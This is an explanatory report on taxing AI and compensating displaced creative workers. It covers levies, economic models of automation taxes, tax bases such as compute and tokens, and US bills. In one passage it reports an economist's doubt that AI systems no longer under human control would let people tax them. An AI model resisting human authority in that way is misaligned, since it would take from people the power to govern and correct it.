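A licence to train on an archive pays for works that already exist. It encourages new ones only if the archive's owner expects to sell those too and passes enough of the money on to the people who make them. The incentive is stronger when AI systems look up current pages to answer questions (retrieval-augmented generation). Questions about yesterday's election require recent reporting, so a publisher that stops reporting will soon have nothing current to license. Szpunar considers this kind of lookup an online use of press articles, which could in some cases entitle publishers to payment that they can't claim for training. Open Future's levy would leave such uses to the market.

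This market suits publishers with well-known titles and daily news. It does less for novelists, whose books take years to write and rarely answer urgent questions, or for illustrators who cannot negotiate with AI companies at all.

A fund can reach those people, but its effect on new work depends on how it pays them. Drexl's surcharge gives little reward for new work. If a new song earns its composer €1,000 from a collecting society, a 5% surcharge adds €50. Project grants pay directly for new work, but artists must spend time applying, and a jury has to guess which projects will be good. A guaranteed income does not require new work, but Irish recipients completed more works than the control group, probably because they had more time.

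Senftleben suggests combining licences with a levy. Every member of a collecting society would receive a basic payment from the levy, but could give it up to negotiate a licence instead. Authors under contract could judge a publisher's AI deal by comparing their share of it with the basic payment. People who object to AI training could leave the scheme and withhold their works.

The best way to fund new work is probably to combine licences for current news with levy-funded grants for slower work such as novels and investigative reporting. That would still give nothing to an illustrator who has lost her clients and left the trade. In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023), Senftleben proposed spending levy money on both cultural and social funds. A government that wanted to help people in the illustrator's position would need to reserve part of the levy for them.

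## Economic arguments for and against taxing automation

A tax on AI raises money but also affects which jobs firms give to people and which to software. Many economists who want the state to help displaced workers still oppose such a tax, because they think other taxes can raise as much money with less waste.

### The case for leaving machines untaxed

The main argument against taxing automation is a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. They asked how a government should raise and redistribute money when every tax discourages something useful. They showed that it should tax what people earn and consume, but not the things firms use in production, such as steel, printing ink or the AI service a publisher uses to make book covers.

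Suppose a tax on AI leads a publisher to spend €500 on a cover that it could have made with AI for €300. The extra €200 of work and materials could have produced something else. If the government leaves AI untaxed, there is €200 more to share, and taxes on incomes and purchases can pass some of it to the displaced illustrator.

The theorem holds only under strict assumptions. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) explain in *Should Robots be Taxed?* that the government must be able to tax every good and every kind of labour at its own rate. It could then cut taxes for illustrators without cutting them for accountants who earn the same. Firms must also compete, the government must be able to tax away any pure profit, and production must not harm bystanders.

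An illustrator and an accountant who each earn €30,000 usually pay the same income tax, because the tax depends on their income and not on how AI has affected their trade. Many countries tax wages more heavily than machines, and a company that dismisses workers does not bear all the costs. Economists have based a different argument for taxing automation on each of these three policy failures.

### When a firm switches to AI to save tax

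Suppose a firm pays €100 for a worker to do a job, of which €30 is tax and €70 goes to her. Her next best use of the time, such as another job, would also be worth €70 to her. An AI system can do the job equally well for €80, so the firm switches and saves €20. The state loses €30 and the worker loses nothing, so society is €10 worse off, because it has used €80 of chips, electricity and engineering to save €70 of the worker's time.

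Suppose a worker costs a firm €100, including €30 in tax on her labour, and an AI that can do her job costs €80. The firm would replace her, although she costs only €70 before tax. A €30 tax on the AI would raise its price to €110, and the firm would keep her. Cutting the tax on her labour to less than €10 would have the same effect, because she would then cost less than €80. If the AI cost only €60, it would be the cheaper option for society too, and the firm would still switch with the AI tax in place, since €90 is less than €100.

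| Cost of AI | Tax on AI | The firm's choice | Firm | State | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €80 | none | AI | +€20 | −€30 | −€10 |
| €80 | €30 | worker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| €60 | none | AI | +€40 | −€30 | +€10 |
| €60 | €30 | AI | +€10 | 0 | +€10 |

A higher tax would also cause waste. With a €50 tax, the AI that costs €60 would sell for €110, and the firm would keep the worker even though the AI would cost society less.

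The example assumes that the AI's price equals the real cost of providing it. If €20 of the €80 were tax on the wages of the engineers who built it, the AI would use only €60 of resources, and the switch would be efficient without any AI tax. In *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?*, Hemel (2019) asks a related question, whether robots are capital or the embedded labour of the people who make them, and rejects the claim that American tax law favours machines. Likewise, if the seller charged €80 for a service that cost €55 to provide, the switch would benefit society, and the only dispute would be over how to divide the gain.

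The example's assumption about the worker can also be wrong. If she cannot find another job and her free time is worth only €40 to her, society loses €40 when the firm switches, and the right tax on AI would be €60.

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) applied this reasoning to the whole American economy. They estimated that taxes took 25.5% to 33.5% of the return to labour, while the share taken from the return to software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reforms. More generous depreciation allowances explain about half of the decline.

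In their model, firms divide production into tasks and give each one to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Everyone belongs to one representative household, so the model leaves out inequality, and the purpose of taxing automation is to raise employment. The best tax rates in the model are 18.22% on labour and 26.65% on capital. Labour gets the lower rate because hiring problems already keep employment too low.

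A government that set the best tax rates on labour and capital would not need a separate tax on automation. If it could not change those rates, the best automation tax would be 10.15%, which would raise employment by 1.14%. Moving to the best labour and capital rates would raise employment by 4.02%, though the welfare gain would be worth only 0.38% of consumption.

A 10.15% tax would not save the job in the example, since the AI would cost the firm about €88 instead of €80. The tax would stop firms from automating only where doing so saves them about a tenth or less. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such low-saving cases "so-so automation". Keeping a person in such a job lowers productivity only slightly, and it avoids the larger loss when someone who wants to work has no job.

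Unlike a general tax on capital, the automation tax modeled by Acemoglu and colleagues would apply only to machines used in tasks where people still have the advantage. In their model, if the government could also change the capital tax, it would combine a 12.9% automation tax with a capital tax of 8.39% instead of 10%. With generative AI, it is hard to separate the uses that should be taxed from those that should not. An illustrator may use an image generator to try out compositions, while her former client uses the same one instead of hiring her.

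Watson's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, a reply published by the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, opposes the tax. Acemoglu and colleagues cite some evidence for that side in their own paper. A study of American counties found that employment was 2% higher in places that benefited more from a tax break on equipment, although wages did not change. Cheaper machines can create jobs as well as replace them, so a badly aimed tax could reduce employment.

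### Taxing robots to reduce inequality

In other models, governments tax automation because it lowers some people's wages relative to others'. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that robots replace workers in routine occupations and make other workers more productive. They also assume that the government can see what people earn but not their occupations or hours.

Suppose a routine worker earns €20,000 a year by working 1,600 hours at €12.50 an hour. If the state tops up incomes of €20,000, an engineer who makes €50 an hour can get the same payment by working only 400 hours. This limits how generous the payment can be. A tax on robots raises the pay of routine workers relative to engineers, so engineers gain less by cutting their hours to qualify, and the state can pay more to low-wage workers.

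The best robot tax in this model is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and then zero. The tax helps older routine workers, who chose their occupation before robots became cheap and cannot change it. It ends because younger people can still choose, and permanent help for routine workers would encourage them to take routine jobs. The plan depends on the government keeping its promise to end the tax, but once a new generation has settled into routine jobs, ministers will be tempted to bring it back to help them too.

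Costinot and Werning (2019), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, make fewer assumptions about how robots and people work together. They show that the size of the tax depends largely on how much a new technology changes wages at different levels of pay. Using estimates for American industrial robots, they calculate a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports Werning's view that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

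The tax may even need to fall as robots improve. Costinot and Werning show that, in a simple model of an economy whose government cares only about the worst-off, cheaper robots increase inequality but lower the best tax on them. Costinot explains that when an economy already has many robots, one more makes little difference to inequality. If the same is true of AI, the case for this kind of tax will weaken as AI spreads, though the estimates come from factory robots, not software that writes or draws.

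Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, oppose any tax on robots because they find that the long-run loss of investment outweighs the benefit of redistribution. They instead recommend a higher consumption tax if machines can easily replace unskilled workers, with the extra revenue going to the displaced.

| Reason for taxing automation | Best tax rate |
|---|---|
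| The state taxes labour too heavily and machines too lightly | 10.15%, or none if it can correct the other taxes |
| Older workers cannot change occupation | 7%, then 3%, then 1%, then none |
| Robots widen the gap in wages | 1% to 3.7% |
| The same, but with large losses of investment | none |

Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, offer a reason to tax automation that does not depend on inequality or other taxes. A company that automates a worker's job loses a customer, but its competitors bear most of the loss. Suppose ten similar firms sell to the same workers, and one layoff cuts their combined sales by €50. The firm that laid off the worker loses €5 and the others lose €45, so it should pay a tax of €45.

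This mechanism could matter if many industries laid people off at once. It is a weak reason to protect illustrators in particular, because they make up a tiny share of any publisher's customers, and the publisher's owners will spend or invest some of the money they save. To set the tax, the state would also need to know how many tasks each firm had automated, although Falk and Tsoukalas think even an imprecise tax would help.

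### Taxation when AI can do most work

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) considers AI that replaces office and creative workers as well as factory workers. It divides workers into cognitive and manual groups, with AI lowering the pay of cognitive workers relative to manual ones. As long as cognitive workers are paid more, this narrows the pay gap, and the best policy is to subsidise AI. Taxing AI becomes optimal once its effect on pay is large enough that cognitive workers consider moving to manual jobs.

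Workers in this model cannot switch between cognitive and manual types, but they might claim support meant for the other group. At first the government has to stop cognitive workers from cutting their hours to claim help meant for manual workers. Later it has to stop manual workers from claiming help meant for cognitive workers. The analysis gives the direction of the tax but not its rate, and adding a basic income does not reverse the result.

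Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, look further ahead, to AI that can do almost all valuable work. In their first stage, wages shrink as a share of the economy but people still consume most of what it produces. Governments then have to rely less on taxing wages. If people work 0.5% more when their take-home pay rises by 1%, and workers earn two-thirds of all income, the paper's formula implies that a tax on labour can raise at most half of national output. If workers' share falls to a tenth, the maximum falls to about 9.5%.

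They would replace much of this revenue with consumption taxes, and warn that taxing robots or compute (the computing power used to train and run AI) at this stage would discourage investment. They would tax tokens, the small units of text or other data by which companies often price AI, only when the final consumer buys them. A parent who buys an AI bedtime story would pay the tax, but an advertising agency that replaces its copywriter with AI would not. The tax would therefore miss much of the AI use that displaces creative workers.

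In the second stage, AI systems use most of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. Taxing people's purchases then raises too little, so governments have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people prefer income now to income next year, which economists commonly put at around 4%.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, agrees that consumption taxes will probably grow but considers this a modest change, because most rich countries already have them. Weinzierl sees helping displaced workers as the harder problem and doubts that a large universal basic income would be enough. The state could instead add to people's pay, including for tasks that are "not remunerative today but deliver substantial personal meaning".

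A subsidy conditional on creative work would suit a poet whose work hardly sells, but the state would have to check how many hours she spent writing or what she produced. The condition may also be unnecessary, since artists in Ireland and New York spent more time on their art after receiving money that did not require it.

Weinzierl also defends taxes on capital, arguing that people may accept an economic system more readily if its biggest winners pay. The same argument could support an AI tax that economists consider slightly wasteful. The argument becomes less useful in the second stage if humans no longer control AI systems, since Weinzierl doubts that the systems would let people tax them.

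### Whether the models fit creative workers

In most of these models, people care about what they can buy and how long they work, but not about what kind of work they do. But many artists stay in the arts even though they could earn more elsewhere, as Throsby's model assumes.

Suppose an illustrator earns €20,000 a year and would need another €15,000 to give up drawing willingly. If she loses her clients to AI and moves to an office job that pays €30,000, her income rises by €10,000, but by her own reckoning she is €5,000 worse off. Under a tax formula based on changes in wages, she would be classed as better off.

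The same attachment can also weaken her claim to support. She chose to earn €20,000 when she could have earned €30,000, so an accountant on €30,000 might ask why he should top up her income. She would receive less in a model that included her enjoyment of the work than in one based only on her pay.

Freelancers who like their work can also respond to AI by charging less. Suppose the worker in the first example is a freelance illustrator who would do the job for as little as €40 after tax. To compete with AI at €80, she can charge €79, pay 30% of it in tax and keep about €55. This avoids waste because the client still hires the illustrator, whose time costs less than the machine. She has lost about €15 on the job, which is a reason to compensate her but not evidence that firms automate too much. The argument about waste applies better to employees with fixed salaries and to sellers on marketplaces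 that set the price.

The tax system's bias against labour is also smaller for some artists. Under Ireland's tax exemption for artists, a qualifying novelist pays no income tax on the first €50,000, while a copywriter pays the normal rate. Such rules also bring a government closer to the conditions Diamond and Mirrlees assumed, because it can tax artists' earnings differently from other people's. It could then help artists by cutting their taxes, and by giving cash to those who earn too little to pay any, without taxing AI.

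For many illustrations, none of the tax rates in these models would change the client's decision to use AI. If making a picture with AI takes €10 of an employee's time and a few cents of software, a 7% tax on the software adds less than a cent. To make the client go back to an illustrator who charges €400, a tax would have to add hundreds of euros to the cost of each picture. By the logic of the first example, such a tax would also be wasteful unless the illustrator's time were worth almost nothing in its next best use.

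A tax on AI might not be wasteful if the public benefited from human art in ways that clients ignored. But a grant for the art would target that benefit better, because the tax would also make translated tax forms and medical software more expensive.

The model of Guerreiro and colleagues fits creative workers best in its treatment of age. A 55-year-old translator resembles the model's older routine workers, and its declining tax would suit a scheme that pays people who entered the trade before a fixed date. The prediction that young people will avoid automated occupations is less convincing for the arts, which many people choose knowing that the pay is bad.

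The threshold in the paper by Growiec and colleagues is also a poor guide for artists. They were taking jobs in cafés and shops long before generative AI, so their interest in manual work is weak evidence that it is time to tax AI.

### Compensation without an AI tax

Ireland pays its artists from general revenue, at a gross cost of about €6 per resident a year. A government could pay displaced creative workers in the same way without deciding what counts as AI.

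A government could also tax workers who earn more because of AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models such a tax, which keeps displaced workers at their old wage. Suppose AI raises the pay of 100 designers from €40,000 to €50,000 and cuts that of 20 illustrators from €30,000 to €15,000. Restoring the illustrators' income costs €300,000, or €3,000 per designer, which leaves each designer €7,000 better off. In the model, both groups can always be at least as well off as before because AI increases total output, although the tax may have to rise as AI improves. Kleven and Zidar (2026), in *Automation and Optimal Taxation*, similarly conclude that governments should respond to automation with more progressive taxes on labour, which take a larger share of income from people who earn more.

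The objection to using general revenue is that AI may reduce it. Wenger (2026) reports in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* that labour taxes bring in two-thirds of US federal revenue. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) simulate the EU's public finances as machines take over more tasks. In their main scenario, output grows by 12%, but budget deficits rise by nearly one percentage point of value added (a measure of total output) if tax rates stay the same and public services grow with demand. In today's EU economy, that would be roughly €150 billion a year, about fifty times the €2.8 billion cost of matching Ireland's scheme across the EU.

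Guerreiro and colleagues reject Bill Gates's argument that a robot tax should replace lost payroll taxes, because automation raises total tax revenue in their model. Revenue also rises in the simulation by Bastani and colleagues, but more slowly than the economy grows. When they hold public services constant in real terms, the deficit falls by 1.5 points. They assume that cash payments grow with the economy, so a large new programme for displaced workers would add to the pressure on the budget.

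Funding these schemes through higher taxes on wages would also widen the gap that makes firms switch to AI too early. This is a small concern for a scheme like Ireland's but a serious one for a scheme that supports millions of people.

An AI tax at the rates in the models would not raise much either. At 3.7%, the highest rate that Costinot and Werning propose for robots, a tax on €10 billion of AI sales would fund about 21,900 payments at the Irish rate. The 10.15% tax would fund about 60,000, if sales did not fall. Economists chose these rates to change firms' decisions or wages, and a tax that discourages AI use collects less. In the first example, the €30 tax on the €80 AI system raises no money, although it preserves the €30 the state collects on the worker's pay.

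Taxing AI and compensating displaced workers are therefore separate decisions. A country that taxes labour much more heavily than software has a reason to correct the imbalance even if it doesn't compensate displaced illustrators. It could also decide that they deserve support if its tax system were already neutral.

### Reserving the money for displaced workers

Some American proposals would combine the two and earmark the revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes a plan by Gabriel Weinberg, of the search company DuckDuckGo, for a 10% surcharge on token charges, with the revenue held in a "lockbox" for displaced workers. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed a token tax that would pay into a workforce fund.

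Supporters of earmarking can cite the Dutch artists' benefit, which ministers abolished despite a good evaluation. A benefit with its own source of revenue is harder to cut quietly. Seattle's Hope Corps, for example, continued after its federal money ended because the city gave it a dedicated tax. Earmarking also makes it clearer to taxpayers why they are paying, especially if the people who gain from AI pay those who lose from it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) uses creative work as an example of costs that AI companies shift onto others, and notes that the government could direct the revenue to the people who bear those costs.

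Revenue from a tax on automation may grow as AI spreads, so a fund for displaced creative workers would have more money when more people needed it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) applies this reasoning to a universal payment that rises with capital income.

AI companies' sales can fall while displacement rises. If the price of tokens halved and customers used 50% more of them, a 10% surcharge on sales would raise a quarter less money, although cheaper AI would probably have displaced more illustrators. If AI sales boomed, a fund that received the surcharge could collect more than it needed while hospitals lacked money. Depending on AI sales would also give the fund's recipients a reason to want more of the technology that displaced them.

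Germany avoids part of this mismatch because it adjusts its levy on artists' fees every year and pays a share of the insurance fund's costs from the federal budget. An AI levy could work the same way, with general revenue making up the difference when sales fell. The tax rate would then change every year, which could make companies more cautious about investing unless the law capped the rate.

Reserving a levy's revenue for artists by law also does not stop a government from cutting its other spending on them. If a state that spends €30 million a year on artists introduces a levy that raises €30 million a year for them, it can withdraw its own €30 million, and artists will be no better off. The law could require the state to maintain its existing arts budget, but inflation would reduce the value of that budget unless the required amount rose with prices.

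## Choosing what to tax, and the effect on innovation

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from a fee on the water that data centres use to a surcharge on employers that lay people off. Most proposals that could fund support for displaced workers would tax one of five things: computing power, tokens, revenue from selling AI, unusually high profits, or the jobs that AI replaces.

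A taxed company may pass the cost on to its customers. Suppose an AI company sells a subscription for $20 a month and the state takes 3%, or 60 cents. If customers can easily switch to an untaxed rival, the company has to keep its price at $20 and accept a smaller profit. If all its rivals pay the same tax and customers need the service, the price will rise to about $20.60. The side with fewer alternatives usually bears more of the cost. Many designers and illustrators subscribe to AI tools, so they could end up paying part of a tax meant to help their displaced colleagues.

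| Tax base | Who pays first | Who probably bears the cost | How to avoid the tax | Effect on investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Data centre owners | AI customers, in time | Build abroad, or train models more efficiently | Fewer data centres |
| Tokens | AI sellers | Mostly customers | Run a free model on one's own computers | Small at a low percentage |
| AI revenue | AI sellers | Customers, or sellers with strong untaxed rivals | Sell AI bundled with other products | Hits low-margin companies hardest |
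| Profits above a normal return | Very profitable companies | Shareholders | Book profits in a low-tax country | Little, if officials can measure the profits |
| Jobs replaced | Employers | Customers and job applicants | Use freelancers, or never hire | Less automation, but also less hiring |

### Compute and data centres

A government can tax compute by charging for AI chips, data centres or the electricity they use. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) mentions a tax on data centres' energy among the plans some American progressives were suggesting before the midterm elections. Such taxes are easy to collect because data centres are hard to hide.

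The main objection to taxing compute is that businesses use it to produce other things. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek holds an unpaid position on an Anthropic advisory council, and Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

If investors want a return of 8% a year, a $1 billion data centre has to earn $80 million a year after its other costs. A 10% tax on building it raises that to $88 million, so they won't build one that would earn $84 million. With fewer data centres, AI becomes more expensive until the remaining ones earn 8% after tax. Investors can put their money into something else, so in the long run most of the cost falls on people and businesses that use AI.

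In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Albrecht compares a compute tax to making ladders expensive in order to protect people who climb trees with their bare hands. Albrecht would rather make ladders cheap enough for everyone and tax the coconuts people gather. The comparison is less convincing for an illustrator, who can already afford an image generator and whose problem is that her clients can too. But taxing the coconuts could still help her, since the state could use the revenue to support her.

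Some proposals would tax only the computing power used to train models, which is a poor measure of what a model is worth or how much work it displaces. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in model capabilities, though compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

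If one company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations and another uses better algorithms to train an equally good one with 10²⁵, a tax on training compute would charge the first company ten times as much, even if the same illustrators lost the same commissions to both models. A tax that applied only above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for reporting models under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar problem for international agreements that would control AI by monitoring compute.

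The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* adds that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient. The tax would also encourage companies to train models abroad, because customers do not need to live near the data centre where a model was trained.

### Tokens

A token tax applies to using AI instead of building it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a percentage to the price when tokens are sold. With a 10% tax, a company that sells $1 worth of tokens owes the government 10 cents. Companies with revenue below a threshold would be exempt.

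They choose a percentage tax over a fixed charge per token because tokens are not a standard unit. Different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the number also depends on the language. A fixed charge would therefore tax some languages more heavily than others, and companies could reduce the tax by designing models that fit more text into each token. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes a sceptic who warns that "if you can’t identify the base of a tax, you’re in trouble".

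A fixed charge also becomes heavier as AI gets cheaper. Suppose the state charges $1 per million tokens, which is roughly 750,000 English words.

| Price of a million tokens | Fixed charge | Fixed charge as a share of the price | Tax at 10% of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 | 10% | $1.00 |
| $1 | $1 | 100% | $0.10 |
| $0.10 | $1 | 1,000% | $0.01 |

The charge would also steer customers towards expensive models. A $10 model costs ten times as much as a $1 model before tax, but only five and a half times as much once both prices include the $1 charge. A student using a cheap model would pay the same tax per token as a bank using the best one.

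Revenue from a fixed charge does not fall with prices, but the charge might one day be many times the price. It would be safer to use a percentage tax and raise the rate when revenue fell short.

Companies could also misreport how many tokens they sell. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud companies that run the models check the figures, in three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the reported number of tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model.
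2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on the average use of that type of model. Norway does something similar when it taxes oil at an official price instead of the price a company reports.
3. As a last resort, the AI company has to show outside auditors how its model generated the output.

Nobody has yet made the first two stages work reliably. The same text can be divided into tokens in several valid ways, a company can secretly substitute a cheaper model, and many models produce "reasoning" tokens that an auditor cannot see. Irwin and colleagues accept that tax officials would have to rely on the third stage for now, although companies would resist it to protect their trade secrets. Some AI companies also own the cloud on which their models run, so they would be checking their own figures.

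Much of this auditing seems unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the price. A tax inspector who can see that a customer paid $500 does not need to know whether the money bought 50 million tokens or 100 million. A percentage tax also works for image generators and artificial voices, which companies may sell by the picture, by the minute or by subscription. Token counts matter more when a company gives AI away or uses it in its own products, because there is no price to tax.

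For the same reason, one argument for taxing tokens rather than compute fails for the percentage tax that Irwin and colleagues propose. They imagine a company that halves the computing needed to write the code for a website. A tax on compute would fall by half although the code displaces as much human work as before, whereas they expect the token tax to stay the same. A fixed charge per token would stay the same, but a percentage tax would fall if the company passed its savings on to customers.

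A customer can avoid the tax completely by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computers. A publisher that generates its book covers this way buys no tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to track such use. That might help with large companies, but a small image generator can run on a good home computer.

Like Korinek and Lockwood, they would exempt business customers, so the tax would not apply to firms that replace illustrators with AI. This undermines another of their reasons for the tax, which is to stop the tax system from encouraging firms to replace workers.

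### Representative Casar's bill

In August 2026, U.S. Representative Greg Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044; U.S. Congress, 2026), which would tax AI used by businesses as well as consumers. The bill is before two House committees.

Under a proposed bill, large AI companies would pay the higher of 2% of the market value of the tokens their models process or 3% of their revenue from AI services, including some transactions with related companies. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that these rates would rise if unemployment exceeded 5%. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said that using two measures would stop companies from gaming the system.

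If a company sold $10 billion of AI services and processed tokens worth $12 billion, its token tax would be $240 million and its revenue tax $300 million, and it would pay the larger amount. The token tax is larger only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, as can happen when a company gives its chatbot away. A search company that sold $1 billion of AI services but used $6 billion of tokens in its own products would owe $120 million instead of $30 million.

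A company that uses an open-weight model to cut its workforce costs would pay the tax, according to Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This would partly close the loophole for models that nobody sells, but officials would have to prove why the company used the model, and a publisher could say that it wanted better covers rather than cheaper ones.

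The bill uses an unemployment measure called U-4, according to PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. U-4 counts people who are looking for work and people who have stopped looking because they think there is none. It would miss much of the displacement in creative work, because American statistics count freelancers as employed if they did even an hour of paid work in the survey week, so an illustrator could lose nine out of ten clients without pushing up the tax rate.

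The money would go into a fund for creating jobs. States, cities, schools, non-profits and others would compete for grants to hire people for at least 30 hours a week, with health insurance and paid family leave. The 17 areas of work include childcare, housing and local news. PRIA reports that up to 20% of the money could go to training. A reporter who lost her job might find another through the scheme. But it would not pay artists a regular income, so the illustrator would have to take one of the new jobs to benefit.

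Casar also argues that the tax would save jobs by offsetting the tax advantage of automation. At 3%, the tax could save only a few jobs, since it would add €2.40 to the price of an €80 AI system.

Another bill, which Senator Mark Kelly introduced in September 2026, would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to fund higher unemployment benefits and programmes for workers (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). The higher benefits would do little for freelancers, most of whom do not qualify.

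### AI revenue

Casar's second measure, like the levy that Mistral proposed in Europe, is a tax on revenue, which a company owes even if it makes no profit. It would therefore bring in money immediately. Ramzanali points out that the leading AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax in the United States.

A revenue tax ignores costs. If a company sells $100 of AI services that cost $97 to provide, a 3% tax takes all of its profit. If a rival sells the same services at the same price but spends only $60 to provide them, the tax takes $3 of its $40 profit. A new company that charges low prices to attract customers would therefore lose a larger share of its profit than an established one with high margins. Exempting small companies helps, but it gives a company just below the threshold a reason to stop growing.

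Taxing every sale can also tax the same AI more than once. Suppose a model developer sells $100 of access to a software company, which uses it to make a design tool that it sells to a publisher for $200. At 3%, the developer owes $3 and the software company owes $6. If one company did both jobs, only $6 would be due, so the tax encourages companies to merge. European countries avoid this with value-added tax (VAT), which lets a business subtract the tax on its purchases from the tax on its sales. An AI tax could let the software company subtract the developer's $3 while still charging the publisher, which is replacing an illustrator.

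Companies can reduce what they owe under a tax on AI revenue by bundling AI with other products. If an office software subscription costs $30 a month and includes an AI assistant, the company can claim that the assistant accounts for only $2. Tax officials could compare this with the price of similar assistants sold separately, or use the value of the tokens, as Casar's bill does.

Digital services taxes, which Britain, France and other countries charge on the local revenue of large online companies, are the closest existing example. When Britain began taxing this revenue at 2% in 2020, Amazon raised several of the fees it charges British sellers by 2%, and Google added 2% to the cost of advertisements shown in Britain. In France, where the rate is 3%, Amazon raised sellers' fees by 3%. The sellers and advertisers may have raised their own prices or accepted smaller profits, so the fee increases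 don't show who ultimately bore the cost.

An AI revenue tax would probably work similarly, with much of the cost passed on to the businesses that use AI. That would suit a scheme meant to make those who gain from replacing creative workers compensate them, but it would disappoint voters who expected AI companies' owners to pay.

### Profits above a normal return

A tax on rents (profits above the minimum needed to attract an investment) should discourage investment the least. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a new model and earn $112 million from it a year later, and its investors require a return of at least 10%, or $110 million in total. The rent is $2 million. If the state takes half of the rent, investors get $111 million and the company still builds the model. If the state takes half of the whole $12 million profit, investors get only $106 million and put their money elsewhere.

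Shareholders would probably bear most of a tax on rents. A company with little competition already charges the price that earns it the most, so raising the price would reduce its earnings even if the state takes half of the rent.

Korinek and Lockwood describe a cash-flow tax that, in theory, officials could design without knowing what return investors want. A company deducts the full cost of an investment at once but cannot deduct interest. If a company invests $100 million and gets back $112 million, under a 50% tax the state in effect pays $50 million of the investment and later takes $56 million of the proceeds. The company puts in $50 million and gets back $56 million, a return of 12%, the same as it would earn without the tax.

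This works only if the state shares losses as well as gains. Suppose ten companies each spend $100 million on a model. Nine earn nothing, and the tenth earns $1.1 billion. Together they earn a normal return of 10%, so there is no rent. But an official who looks only at the winner sees $990 million above the $110 million its investors required. Taking half of that would leave the ten companies with $605 million from the $1 billion they spent, and few investors would try again. To avoid this, the state would have to pay $50 million to each of the nine failures, which would be hard to explain to voters.

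Some rents are easier to identify. Korinek and Lockwood mention land, datasets that nobody can replicate, and profits from a lack of competition. But the prospect of dominating a market may have persuaded investors to take the risk, in which case part of the later profit is not rent.

Companies can avoid taxes on profits by moving the profits to low-tax countries. For example, a subsidiary in a low-tax country can own a company's AI models and charge the other subsidiaries for using them, so the profit appears in that country. Irwin and colleagues consider this a major weakness of existing taxes on digital companies.

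A fund for creative workers also needs money soon, because illustrators are losing commissions now. The companies that make the leading models have no profits to tax, so a tax on rents would have to include suppliers and distributors that already earn a lot from AI, such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. Otherwise the fund would start with almost no money.

### Jobs replaced by AI

A government could tax employers for each job they give to a machine. This would collect money directly from firms that displace workers, but it is the hardest of the five taxes to administer. The tax office would need to know whether a firm dismissed someone because of AI, and a new program rarely takes over a person's whole job. Palagashvili told a US Senate committee that automating tasks should not be equated with job loss, because employment has not fallen as fast as machines have taken over tasks.

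Companies could avoid a tax on AI layoffs by blaming them on weak sales, or by letting people leave and not replacing them. A new company that used AI from the start would have nobody to dismiss, so it would pay no tax while competing with an older firm that had paid for each job it cut.

The tax would miss most displaced creative workers, because a publisher that stops commissioning freelance illustrators does not eliminate a job. Germany could in principle tax any fall in the fees firms pay artists, since firms already report those fees for the insurance levy. But a publisher that printed fewer books would also owe the tax.

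Taxing layoffs can also make firms reluctant to hire. If a firm expects a 50% chance of having to pay $10,000 when AI takes over a new employee's job, hiring her costs an extra $5,000 on average. Inexperienced workers could suffer the most. Palagashvili says the clearest signs of trouble so far are among people aged 22 to 25 entering occupations where AI can do much of the work. Employers seem to be hiring fewer of them, and a tax on layoffs would not discourage that.

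### Whether taxes drive away inventors and companies

Opponents of AI taxes worry most that they would slow progress. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that taxing computing power could reduce productivity gains and weaken American competitiveness. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, also opposes the idea in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026). No country has had a large AI tax for long enough to provide direct evidence, but economists have studied how other taxes affect invention.

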